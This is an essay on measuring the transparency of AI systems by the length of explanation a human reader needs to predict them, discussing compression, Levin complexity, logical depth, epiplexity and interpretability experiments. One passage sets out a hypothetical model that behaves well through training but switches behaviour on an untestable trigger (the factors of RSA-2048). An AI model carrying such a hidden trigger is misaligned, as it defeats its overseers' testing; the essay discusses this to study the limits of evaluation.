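People who rely on calculators are a harder case, since under UC* they get credit only for what they can generate from their own representations. He replies that a scientist who needs a computer still knows what kind of result to expect and how to get the exact figure, and can remember it afterwards. The scientist still understands the theory when the computer freezes, while somebody who only knows which button to press understands very little.

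That last verdict matters for the definition of transparency, which allows the reader tools. If the tools include a copy of the system, "run it and see" is a sufficient explanation of any system, and one of the shortest. The definition therefore has to exclude the system itself from the reader's tools.

### The stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding makes compression possible but is not itself compression. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who also shortens the records, by rewriting them in shorthand. The stenographer has compressed the same data as Kepler but learned nothing about the planets. On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected, which lets a person predict what will happen. People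 don't have to store what they can predict, so a good model also lets them compress, and Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

The stenographer may have grasped something, since shorthand relies on patterns in the notation, and the same abbreviations would work on other texts that use it. File compressors also rely on patterns in the symbols they compress. Researchers have even turned an ordinary compressor into a crude data generator, but its predictions are about the symbols, not what they describe.

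UC*'s restriction to compression that people would really use doesn't exclude the stenographer, because people really do use shorthand. UC* also requires the information to be useful in context. An astronomer wants to know where Venus will be on dates that Brahe never recorded, and the shorthand can't supply that, so UC* ranks Kepler's understanding above the stenographer's. But compare the stenographer with somebody who has memorised the same catalogue in longhand. Both can generate exactly the same information about the planets, and the stenographer does it from a shorter representation. UC* therefore implies that the stenographer understands the heavens better, which is hard to believe. The objection shows that understanding and compression are not identical, but it needs this narrower comparison to do so.

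In the formula for transparency, the question set determines how Kepler's laws compare with the stenographer's shorthand. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 entries of 40 bits each, and shorthand halves them. The shorthand then takes 200,000 bits, and covering twice as many dates would take 400,000. Kepler's laws and a few numbers for each planet's orbit take the same space however many dates the questions cover, provided the tolerance allows for small errors. An abbreviated table could score better than a law of nature only if the questions cover a few dates, all of them already in the catalogue.

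Queloz and Beckmann explain why people want their principles so short, which neither account so far does. They describe four pressures on human understanding. The first two are that people need to be able to predict things, and that their understanding has to fit into a finite memory in a form they can think with. Those pressures rule out enormous models, but they don't explain a preference for three laws over thirty. The other two are social. People need to find out quickly whom to trust, so experts need a form of understanding they can demonstrate in a short conversation. People also learn from each other, so teachers need a form they can get across to a student in a lesson. Where only accuracy counts, Queloz and Beckmann expect "opaque understanding", which predicts well but which nobody can state. Their examples are neural networks and large climate models.

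This is a hypothesis about why people have the concept of understanding, and it is supported by examples, not measurements. If it is correct, it gives a reason to care about the length of a message, since the definition of transparency puts a reader in roughly the position of the student. It also weakens the link between shortness and insight, because people may favour brief principles partly for being easy to teach and making a good impression. Some knowledge never becomes a message. A chess grandmaster has a feel for positions that is hard to put into words, and Queloz and Beckmann count this as understanding in a compressed but tacit form. Similarly, someone who has worked with a piece of software for years may predict it very well but be unable to write anything that would help the next person. By the formula, the software could still be opaque to that person.

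Queloz and Beckmann also make the preference for brevity adjustable. They describe people as seeking the model M that minimises

$$L(D_{\text{future}}\mid M)+\lambda L(M)$$

where the first term is the surprise that future data would cause and λ is the weight given to a short model. A physicist might set λ high, and an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture might set it low. Nothing in the idea of understanding fixes its value. The claim that shorter explanations give better understanding avoids the question, since it covers only explanations that allow the same predictions. A comparison of a short rough explanation with a long exact one can't avoid it.

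### Short systems that are hard to follow

In one example from logic, fewer principles seem to give less understanding. Textbooks use several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that the stroke ↑, which means "not both", is enough by itself. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1993 that a system with only the stroke is more unified than the usual ones but much worse for understanding. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which has 11 symbols instead of 3, and "A if and only if B" takes 43.

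Wilkenfeld says that most people can only memorise the stroke system by rote, so it compresses nothing for them. Queloz and Beckmann call it a false economy because it shrinks the vocabulary but lengthens everything people want to say with it, though they add that discovering the stroke taught logicians something about logic itself. A weakness in their reply is that a short glossary defining the usual connectives in terms of the stroke removes the extra length, so for a large enough body of logic the two systems need almost the same number of bits. The stroke system is still very hard to use without the glossary, but the formula for transparency accounts for that labour through the time limit, not through length.

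*Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) keeps the idea that understanding is a kind of compression but adds structure. It models what a person understands as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points might be facts or causes, and the lines are the relations between them. Take four points a, b, c and d, with lines a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d. One can describe this graph by listing the four lines, or by saying that every pair of points is joined except a–d and b–d. In a large graph, a general rule with a few exceptions can be much shorter than a full list.

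A more compressed graph isn't always more useful. Computer scientists can store a graph as a grid with a cell for every pair of points, or as a list of each point's neighbours. The grid is usually bigger, but checking whether two points are connected takes only one look, while the list may need searching. Morales Carbonell concludes that compression helps with some tasks and hinders others, and suggests that the degree of understanding should also depend on how well connected the graph is. In the example, losing the line a–b does little harm because a route through c remains, but losing c–d cuts off d. The student's memorised proof is like a chain that breaks if any link is lost, while the logician's knowledge has many alternative routes. Extra connections usually take extra bits, so connectedness and brevity can conflict. As he says, whether human memory stores anything in this way is an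 empirical question.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity doesn't make a system harder to explain. On one account of explanation they use, a fact is explained once it follows logically from true premises that include a law. An argument with more premises is longer but still explains the fact, so complexity can't make a neural network less explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that hospital staff use to sort mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. One can explain any of its classifications by listing every weight in the network and every number in the image, together with the rule that the network picks the most probable category. No doctor could understand this explanation, but it would still be an explanation. To make it understandable, they propose what they call interpretation, which replaces one explanation with another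 that is easier to understand. For instance, if a network returns the absolute value of its input and a user cares only about positive inputs, the explanation can be "it returns its input".

Most of this disagreement is about words. Under the definition of transparency, any message counts as an explanation, so a list of the network's weights is also one, but it doesn't bring a human reader's errors below the tolerance within the time limit. Nearly every network is explainable in Erasmus and colleagues' sense, so the word can't help anyone choose between two of them.

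They note in passing that understanding a statement doesn't guarantee understanding an equivalent one, such as its translation into another language. This point is more damaging, because it means two explanations can have the same content and length and still leave the same reader with different amounts of understanding. Preferring the shorter explanation doesn't help to choose between them. Fixing the language solves only part of the problem, because one language can express the same thing in both familiar and unfamiliar ways.

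### Identity or correlation

Even if understanding isn't compression, a definition of transparency based on length may still be sound, depending on what people want from it. Someone who only wants to know what a system will do needs no theory of understanding, because the definition counts an explanation as sufficient only if it lets the reader predict the system. For that purpose, transparency is the amount of explanation a reader needs to make those predictions.

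A stronger link is needed when people treat a good score as a sign that they understand the system, and so rely on it in new circumstances or try to repair it. The score must then correlate with understanding, though the two need not be identical. One could test this by giving readers the shortest known sufficient explanations of several systems and checking whether readers of the shorter explanations also do better at things the score leaves out. Queloz and Beckmann list suitable signs of understanding: stating the principle, handling unusually hard cases, answering "what if" questions, and making systematic rather than erratic mistakes. Neither they nor Wilkenfeld reports such a test. Wilkenfeld says his guide is mostly his own intuitions about cases, and he calls the prospect of quantifying understanding speculative.

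There is some reason to expect the correlation to be weak for small systems and stronger for large ones. For a parity system with five inputs, a table of all the answers takes 32 bits and the word "parity" takes 42. A reader given the shorter explanation, the table, can answer every question without noticing the rule. With twenty inputs, the table takes more than a million bits, while the word still takes 42. When there are too many questions to list, a short explanation has to use some regularity in the system's behaviour, and a reader who can apply the explanation has at least grasped that regularity.

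## When a short explanation is of no use to a human

Some explanations are short, complete and correct, but don't help a human predict the system. The most important example is the recipe for a trained neural network, which consists of the training program, the training examples and the random seed, a number the program uses to generate the network's starting parameters. Running the program with the same examples and seed produces the same network, provided the computer rounds its sums the same way.

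The recipe for training a network can be far shorter than the network itself. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so its recipe needs no recorded games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training method in a short program, while the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. Ten million parameters at 32 bits each take 320 million bits, while a training program of 1,000 lines, with 40 seven-bit characters a line, takes 280,000 bits. But reading those 1,000 lines doesn't enable anyone to predict which move AlphaZero will play.

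Lillicrap and Kording use this gap to advise neuroscientists. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students on a deep learning course come to understand those lines. After training, researchers can inspect all of the network's millions of parameters, but they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already asked what it means to understand an artificial network when one knows every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training examples.

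Lillicrap and Kording think the trouble is that the world is complicated. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expect any short list to leave out a lot that matters. Object recognition also depends on many particular facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work this out from a general principle. A network learns such facts from its examples, and a person who heard a million photographs described one after another would not grasp the whole. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns, because its learning rules may be compact even if what it has learned is not.

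The recipe gives the learning rule and the layout, which explain enough for an engineer to build a network for a different task. The parameters alone would hardly help with that. But the recipe doesn't explain what this network will do with this photograph.

Incompressibility is only part of the reason people can't predict what a large network will do; the amount of arithmetic also matters. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 3.2 million bits, or about 460,000 characters, the length of an ordinary novel. A person can read that much, but can't do arithmetic with all those parameters each time they want to predict how the network will label a photograph.

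The formula for transparency rules out the recipe because a reader can't use it to make good enough predictions within the time limit. Measures without a reader or a time limit, such as Rao's, allow it. The restriction on the reader's tools has to go further than withholding the system, though, because a reader with the recipe and a fast computer can build another copy.

### Short rules with long working

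The same problem arises without any network or data. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits can specify any rule. Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Rule 30 is the same, except that when a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value.

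Finzi and colleagues trained networks to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The networks learned rule 15 almost at once. Each step of rule 15 flips every cell and shifts the row by one place, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the final row is the starting row shifted by 48 places. The networks made no progress on rule 30. It seems to have no such shortcut, so a person would have to fill in all 64 × 48 = 3,072 cells. Both rules can be written in eight bits, but a person with a minute to spare could use only rule 15 to predict the final row.

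The clearest example is a system that takes its answers from the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. Such a generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses, except by a negligible margin. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes they do.) The generator and the seed are a short, exact explanation of the system. Without the seed, a reader can do no better than guess the answers. But even a person who has the seed might need days of careful arithmetic to work out what a computer finds in a moment.

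Game-tree search is a more familiar example. A simple chess program tries every move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the final positions and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. This method, called minimax, is easy to understand. But if the program examines 918,912 positions before it moves, a person who checks one position a second needs almost eleven days to predict that move.

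### Limits on time and tools

A time limit classifies all these cases correctly, but it imposes a sharp, arbitrary cutoff. The chess program goes from opaque to transparent when a person has two weeks per move instead of one, and nothing about the program explains why either limit should be the standard.

People also make mistakes, which is a less arbitrary reason to count a long calculation against a system's transparency. Suppose a careful person gets one step in a thousand wrong. Their chance of filling in 3,072 cells without a mistake is then about 5 per cent, and under rule 30 an early mistake spreads to neighbouring cells. Even with unlimited time, a reader who doesn't check the work will fail to predict the system within a low error tolerance.

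Allowing only pen and paper is a weak restriction on its own. Barnett's theory simulatability, which sets no limit on working time, admits minimax, as Barnett intended, but it also admits training recipes, as one of Barnett's commenters noticed. If training the parity network with 81 parameters takes 1,000 passes through the 256 inputs, it needs about 124 million arithmetic operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per example. A person doing one operation a second could finish in just under four years.

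A time limit keeps the amount of computation small if the person has only pen and paper, but a laptop can do billions of operations in a minute. For engineers, who do have laptops, a better limit would be on the number of steps their tools may carry out, set well below the number needed to run or retrain the system.

### Adding time to length

Another way to deal with long working is to charge for it, as the Kt complexity that a commenter recommended to Barnett does. This is Levin's cost, which Levin (2026) uses in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984. In bits,

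$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{|p|+\log_2 t(p)\}$$

where p ranges over the programs that print x, and t(p) is the number of steps p takes. The logarithm makes sense for someone who is searching for a program. One more bit of length doubles the number of candidates to try, and doubling the running time doubles the work on each candidate, so both add 1 to the cost. Levin shows that searching in order of this cost is as fast as any search method, up to a constant factor.

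For a human reader the exchange rate is absurd:

| Task | Steps | Time at one step a second | Bits added by Levin's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of eight inputs | 8 | 8 seconds | 3 |
| Rule 30, 64 cells, 48 steps | 3,072 | 51 minutes | 12 |
| One move of the chess program | 918,912 | 11 days | 20 |
| Training the parity network | 124 million | 4 years | 27 |
| Training a large language model | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ years | 83 |

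Training a large language model adds 83 bits to Levin's measure, as much as 12 characters of English. The measure would therefore rank a training recipe as more transparent than a slightly longer rule that anyone can apply in seconds. A steeper penalty for time, such as one bit per second, would separate the two cases better, but someone would have to justify that rate.

Charles Bennett's logical depth avoids the choice by keeping time and length separate. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Every quick way of producing such an object therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions. A list of coin tosses is shallow, because "print this list" is quick and can't be shortened. A long list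 of the chess program's moves is deep if minimax has no shortcut. A program can print the moves quickly if it contains the whole list, but it is then much longer than it needs to be.

Depth explains why the recipe is of no use to a human, though it can't replace length as a measure of transparency, because the random table is about as shallow as the parity rule. Bennett calls one object deep relative to another if every near-shortest program for getting from the second to the first is slow, and a network's answers are plausibly deep relative to its recipe. He also proved a "slow growth law", which says that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. A reader with a minute per question is a fast process. So if a system's answers are deep, an explanation that lets someone produce them quickly must also be deep, and somebody has to do the long computation beforehand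 and put the results into the explanation.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

Epiplexity makes the observer's limits part of the measure. Finzi and colleagues start from the two-part description of MDL but allow only programs that run within T steps. Let X be the data and P a program that assigns probabilities to them. The best program is the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]$$

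The length of this program is the epiplexity of X, the amount of structure an observer with T steps can use. The second term, the average surprisal that remains, is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that observer.

Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every outcome the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove nearly the same for pseudorandom generators. If a generator stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, and ε(k) is the negligible advantage an efficient program can have in recognising the output, the entropy is more than n − 2 − nε(k) and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε(k). The output is simple by both Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's cost, since a short program can generate it quickly, but it counts as noise under epiplexity because it looks random to anyone without the seed.

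A low epiplexity therefore doesn't make a system transparent. The parity rule and the random table both have low epiplexity, and only the entropy distinguishes them. To measure transparency, one would fix the tolerated error in advance and find the shortest program that meets it within T steps.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues encode the training run instead of the network's parameters, because storing the parameters would exaggerate how much the network has learned. The encoded run is again a recipe for producing the network, but the time the observer spends on training counts towards T.

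One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows what happens when an observer doesn't have enough computing power to use the simple rule. They trained networks to predict a row of cells after 64 steps of rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide. Some networks had to give the final row directly, while others also wrote out every fourth row along the way. At low computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they were learning to recognise more kinds of patterns and collisions. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues regard this drop as unusual and expect that more computing normally reveals more structure in natural data.

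Epiplexity matches common sense on game-tree search. An observer with unlimited time can describe perfect chess briefly, as minimax carried through to the end of every game. An observer with a realistic computing budget needs something more like AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters. People have small computing budgets, so the shortest explanation they can use may be much longer than the shortest one that exists. Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a better basis for measuring explanations because standard complexity assumes unlimited computing, which makes it a poor model of humans. But the observers in these experiments were computers with budgets of up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a program that suits them may not suit a person.

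### What the reader already knows

A chess programmer can learn nearly everything about a simple program from "Minimax, four plies, material count", which has 35 characters. (A ply is one player's move, and a material count adds up the values of the pieces.) Someone who has never played chess needs a page or two. Conditional complexity allows for this in theory, because it measures the length of the shortest program that can use what the reader already knows as input, but nobody can write out everything a person knows. The 100 lines of code that impressed Lillicrap and Kording are a short explanation only for readers who have taken the course and computers with large software libraries installed.

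A familiar word can replace a great deal of evidence. A reader who knows the word "parity" can understand a parity rule without seeing any examples. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many random examples to discover such a rule.

If an explanation uses a word that the reader has to be taught, the teaching counts towards its length, just as a glossary does. Otherwise a developer could give readers a two-week course on the system, call them experts, and report that one sentence was enough. Knowledge that readers already had shouldn't count, so whoever runs the test has to specify the readers' background before choosing the system.

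Gauderis and colleagues similarly split the length of an explanation into the length of a description of the model's parts and wiring, which depends only on the model, and the length needed to relate those parts to ideas the reader has. A simpler decomposition improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it lengthens the interpretation. Suppose a new concept takes 2,000 bits to teach and shortens the description of each system that uses it by 500 bits. Teaching the concept makes the total explanation 1,500 bits longer for one such system, but 3,000 bits shorter for ten. A system's transparency therefore depends partly on what else the reader has to learn.

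An explanation that is short in bits can still take a long time to learn. A student can read the definition of an unfamiliar mathematical idea in a minute but need weeks of practice to use it reliably. The time limit should therefore cover studying the explanation as well as answering the questions.

Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that shortening the description will usually help people too, because the regularities a successful model uses are often ones people can understand. Their proofs don't depend on this conjecture.

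### Whether large networks have usable explanations

Filan proposed turning networks into pseudocode in 2018. Wei Dai, the programmer behind the cryptographic library Crypto++, doubted in a comment that people would be able to understand the result. Programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand somebody else's. Dai had once rewritten a whole compression routine because a bug was too hard to find, and the new version was easier to understand but significantly slower. Dai guessed that if training produced a human-level AI and rewarded only ability, the pseudocode would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with so many interacting modules that no team could understand it. Dai thought that training for both ability and clarity would be much harder, perhaps impossible.

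The interactions between modules are the worst part of this prediction. If a network has 1,000 modules and each takes an hour to understand, a small team can understand them all in a few months. But 1,000 modules form 499,500 pairs, and at an hour per pair one person would need about 250 working years. Filan's answer was that training could penalise some fairly simple quantity that makes networks hard to understand, and he was researching ways to make networks modular, so that most parts wouldn't interact. Dai had suggested applying the method only to small, separately trained modules that matter for safety. Filan wanted to go further because he feared that many small modules would be hard to combine without errors building up, and that a few large ones would be as hard to interpret as the original network.

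A commenter on Filan's later post compared networks to laptops. Despite a lot of training in computer science, the commenter didn't understand how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, even though laptops, unlike neural networks, are designed to be understandable and have good teaching material. Filan replied that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them, which understand the intermediate parts and how they fit together, and can treat the rest as a small random error rate. The commenter dropped the example and said the point was only that such understanding is hard. Handing a laptop to nineteenth-century scientists would have been a closer comparison, though the commenter thought it overstated the difficulty.

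The commenter estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train, a ratio of 50,000 to 1. Filan expected later efforts to be much cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for. He also used published scaling laws to estimate how the cost of training grows with a network's size. A language model's loss, the penalty for its wrong predictions, falls roughly as C^(−0.05) with training cost C and as N^(−0.08) with the number of parameters N. Equating the two gives C proportional to N^1.6. The work of understanding a network could then grow somewhat faster than its size without outgrowing the cost of training, though Filan said it wasn't obvious that one may equate the two laws.

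The commenter thought developers could either build a system from small modules they already understood, which would probably make it less capable, or train the whole system at once and then try to decipher it, as if it were a laptop that had fallen from the sky. Filan proposed combining the approaches by training a moderately capable network, working out what its modules do, and reusing them in a more capable one.

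Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped that such research would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By 2025 he regarded it as one useful tool among many. His later view is closer to what Dai expected than to what Filan hoped for, but he was judging the methods people have tried, and there could be a usable explanation that nobody has found.

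## What the reader must be able to predict

Whether a network has a usable explanation depends on what the reader must predict and how often the reader may be wrong. The parity sentence is right for 98.4 per cent of the patched system's inputs, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about the four exceptions. Any average has this weakness. With a tolerance of ε, the reader can get every question in a group wrong, as long as the group makes up no more than a share ε of the question set.

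More testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If one input in a million sets off bad behaviour, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such an input, and raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about three million inputs. In *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*, Filan describes a trigger that no test could include. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody knew when he wrote in 2020. A system might behave well throughout its training but differently once it sees those primes. Its developers can't show it the primes, but the system could recognise them with a single multiplication. "It behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048" is a short explanation, so by the formula such a system could be quite transparent, even though the explanation would be hard to find.

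Filan also gives reasons why situations in training are a poor sample of later ones. A system in use can affect which situations it faces. People may change their behaviour to exploit it or because they have learned from its predictions. The question set therefore depends partly on the system.

One remedy is to give the important questions their own tolerance. A user of the patched system might accept errors on 2 per cent of ordinary inputs but none on the four exceptions, and an explanation would have to meet both limits. The choice of error measure also matters. If one explanation of a weather program always leaves the reader 1 degree off, and another leaves the reader exactly right 99 times in 100 but 50 degrees off the other time, the second has a smaller average error (0.5 degrees) but a much larger maximum error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations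 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss Dmitry's Koan, the maxim that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that people must also choose what precision means, and that both choices depend on what the explanation is for.

### One answer, familiar inputs and new conditions

If a reader has to predict only one yes-or-no answer, and the person writing the explanation knows which, the shortest explanation is the answer itself, which takes one bit for any system. The length of the explanation therefore measures transparency only if the writer doesn't know which question the reader will have to answer. An explanation of a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, is useful to the extent that it helps the reader predict the system's answers to other inputs, for instance whether a higher income would have changed the result.

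To predict a system over a familiar range of inputs, a reader needs a rule, such as the parity sentence. To predict it under new conditions, such as inputs unlike any it has received or changes to the system itself, the reader may need more. Suppose an engineer deletes middle unit 3, which detects three or more ones, from the hand-built parity network. The network then outputs 1 only when the input has exactly one 1, and 120 of its 256 answers change. Nobody could predict this from the parity sentence alone. A reader who also knows what each middle unit detects and how the last unit combines their outputs can work it out in a minute or two, but explaining those details takes several sentences. Someone who has to repair the network needs this longer explanation, so the network is less transparent to them than to someone who only uses it.

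### Whether prediction is enough for explanation

The definition of transparency treats an explanation as sufficient once the reader can predict the system. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether explanation and prediction are so closely related. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, held that the two have the same logical structure, in which an event is deduced from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first and makes more room for the mercury. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass did. Someone could use this reasoning to explain the drop after seeing it or to predict it beforehand.

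Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, "a tyre blew out at high speed" doesn't fully explain why a car overturned, because many cars stay upright after a tyre blows out. But the definition of transparency relies on the converse, that whatever lets people predict a thing also explains it. The best-known counterexamples are to this converse claim.

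A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, as Friedman noted. Low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, so jamming the needle wouldn't prevent the storm.

The flagpole is a harder case because the bad explanation contains no accidental correlation. If the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The same geometry gives the pole's height from the shadow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that both deductions meet Hempel's conditions. But only the deduction from the pole's height is an explanation. Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel's theory deals only with logical form, while Salmon's requires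 real processes that connect the facts.

Kitcher tried to show, without assuming anything about causes, that a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. Scientists already explain the sizes of things, from mountains to organisms, by how they originated and what has happened to them since. This pattern of argument also covers the flagpole, since somebody made it that long. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, because plenty of objects cast no shadow. A theory that counts patterns therefore keeps only the first.

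In effect, Kitcher defeats the shadow explanation by widening the question set until that explanation fails. Barnes objected in 1992 with a case where widening doesn't help. Newton's laws work in both directions of time, so an astronomer can calculate the planets' present positions from their future ones as easily as the reverse. The two patterns of calculation use the same laws and apply to the same cases, yet most people think that only the earlier positions explain the later ones. Kitcher could have replied that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he didn't.

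Questions about interventions do separate the two directions. Nudging a planet today changes where it will be next year but not where it was last year. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens its shadow, but casting more shade on the ground doesn't change the pole. Kitcher couldn't use such questions because they assume causes, which he wanted to derive from explanations. The definition of transparency isn't meant to derive causes, so it can include these questions. The barometer is a good explanation if the only question is "Will there be a storm?", but the reader needs to know about air pressure if the set also includes "Will there be a storm if I jam the needle?"

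The formula handles another classic counterexample without modification. Men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so he won't get pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills are irrelevant. "Men don't get pregnant" is shorter and predicts more, so a measure based on the shortest explanation leaves out the pills.

### Matching the outputs by a different route

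A simple imitation of a model raises the same problem as the barometer. Suppose someone explains the hand-built parity network this way: "Start with 0, read the inputs one at a time, and flip the result at every 1." This explanation predicts all 256 outputs, but the network counts all the 1s at once instead of reading the inputs one at a time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation behaviourally faithful, because its outputs match the network's, but not explanatorily faithful. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation to give intermediate values at each layer that closely match those of the network's own units, over a stated range of inputs. They make this the goal of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by the computations inside it, because a description that matches only the outputs could be wrong about how the network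 produces them. The decision trees of Wu and colleagues, for instance, imitate a network's answers without following its calculations.

The flipping story is always right about the unaltered network, but it can mislead a reader about what happens when somebody changes the network. A reader who believes the story might expect the network to ignore the third input if unit 3 is removed. That prediction is wrong for 122 of the 256 inputs, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

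The formula doesn't need a separate clause for explanatory faithfulness, because the question set can cover it. The set can include questions about intermediate values or the effects of deleting parts when someone needs the answers, and omit them otherwise. Requiring the explanation to match every step would make it longer for readers who only want to predict the output. The argument for requiring it anyway is that a network's real mechanism should also be the best guide to what it does on unfamiliar inputs.

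### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether examining the inside of a network can predict how it will behave on inputs unlike its training data. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the correct answer for every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The new strings, such as `))((`, had equal numbers of each bracket but broke this second requirement, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

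The networks were transformers, the kind behind today's language models, with one, two or three layers. Li and colleagues also varied their width, the penalty on large parameters, the random starting values and the order of the training examples. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but they treated 1,000 new strings very differently. Sixty-six accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18, all with one layer, judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on the familiar strings. Someone who tested the networks only on familiar strings would have thought them nearly identical.

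Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which assign a weight to each position in the input. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigned from the marker at the end of a string, using familiar strings only. Some heads consistently separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did so on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of position, and predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

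Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96 per cent went on to reject more than half of the new strings. But testing for a hierarchical head identified only 68 per cent of the networks that did so. The test also can't distinguish a network that counts from one that looks only at the first bracket, because neither has such a head.

Li and colleagues then compared this forecast with two others, one based on five simple statistics of the attention weights and one based on the training settings alone (layers, width and penalty). Each score below is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

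| Basis of the forecast | Held-out networks, chosen at random | Held-out networks, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a table of past results from networks with the same settings, a reader could make better predictions from a network's settings than from its attention weights. There were only 18 combinations of settings, so naming one takes just over 4 bits. For unfamiliar settings, the table was almost useless, but the attention weights still helped.

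The forecast could work without the heads causing the behaviour. Li and colleagues tested what the heads contributed by replacing their attention weights with equal ones. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but the effect on new strings depended on the type of head. Some heads always give more weight to the positions that break the nesting rule, and networks with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads switch their preference according to how the string ends. These were a sign that a network would follow the rule, but they worked against it, since networks with these heads followed the rule more after the change.

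This reversal appears when Li and colleagues sort the heads by what they do on the new strings, but the forecasts sort them by what they do on familiar strings. A quarter of the switching heads behave differently on the new ones. When the heads were sorted as in the forecasts, equalising the weights tended to weaken nesting for both types. So the experiment shows that a sign of a rule need not support the rule, but it doesn't show that the forecasts relied mainly on heads that opposed it.

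A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences were again more likely to follow the correct rule, although disabling these heads had almost no effect. Of the models with such a head, 76 per cent followed the rule, and those models made up 85 per cent of all that followed it.

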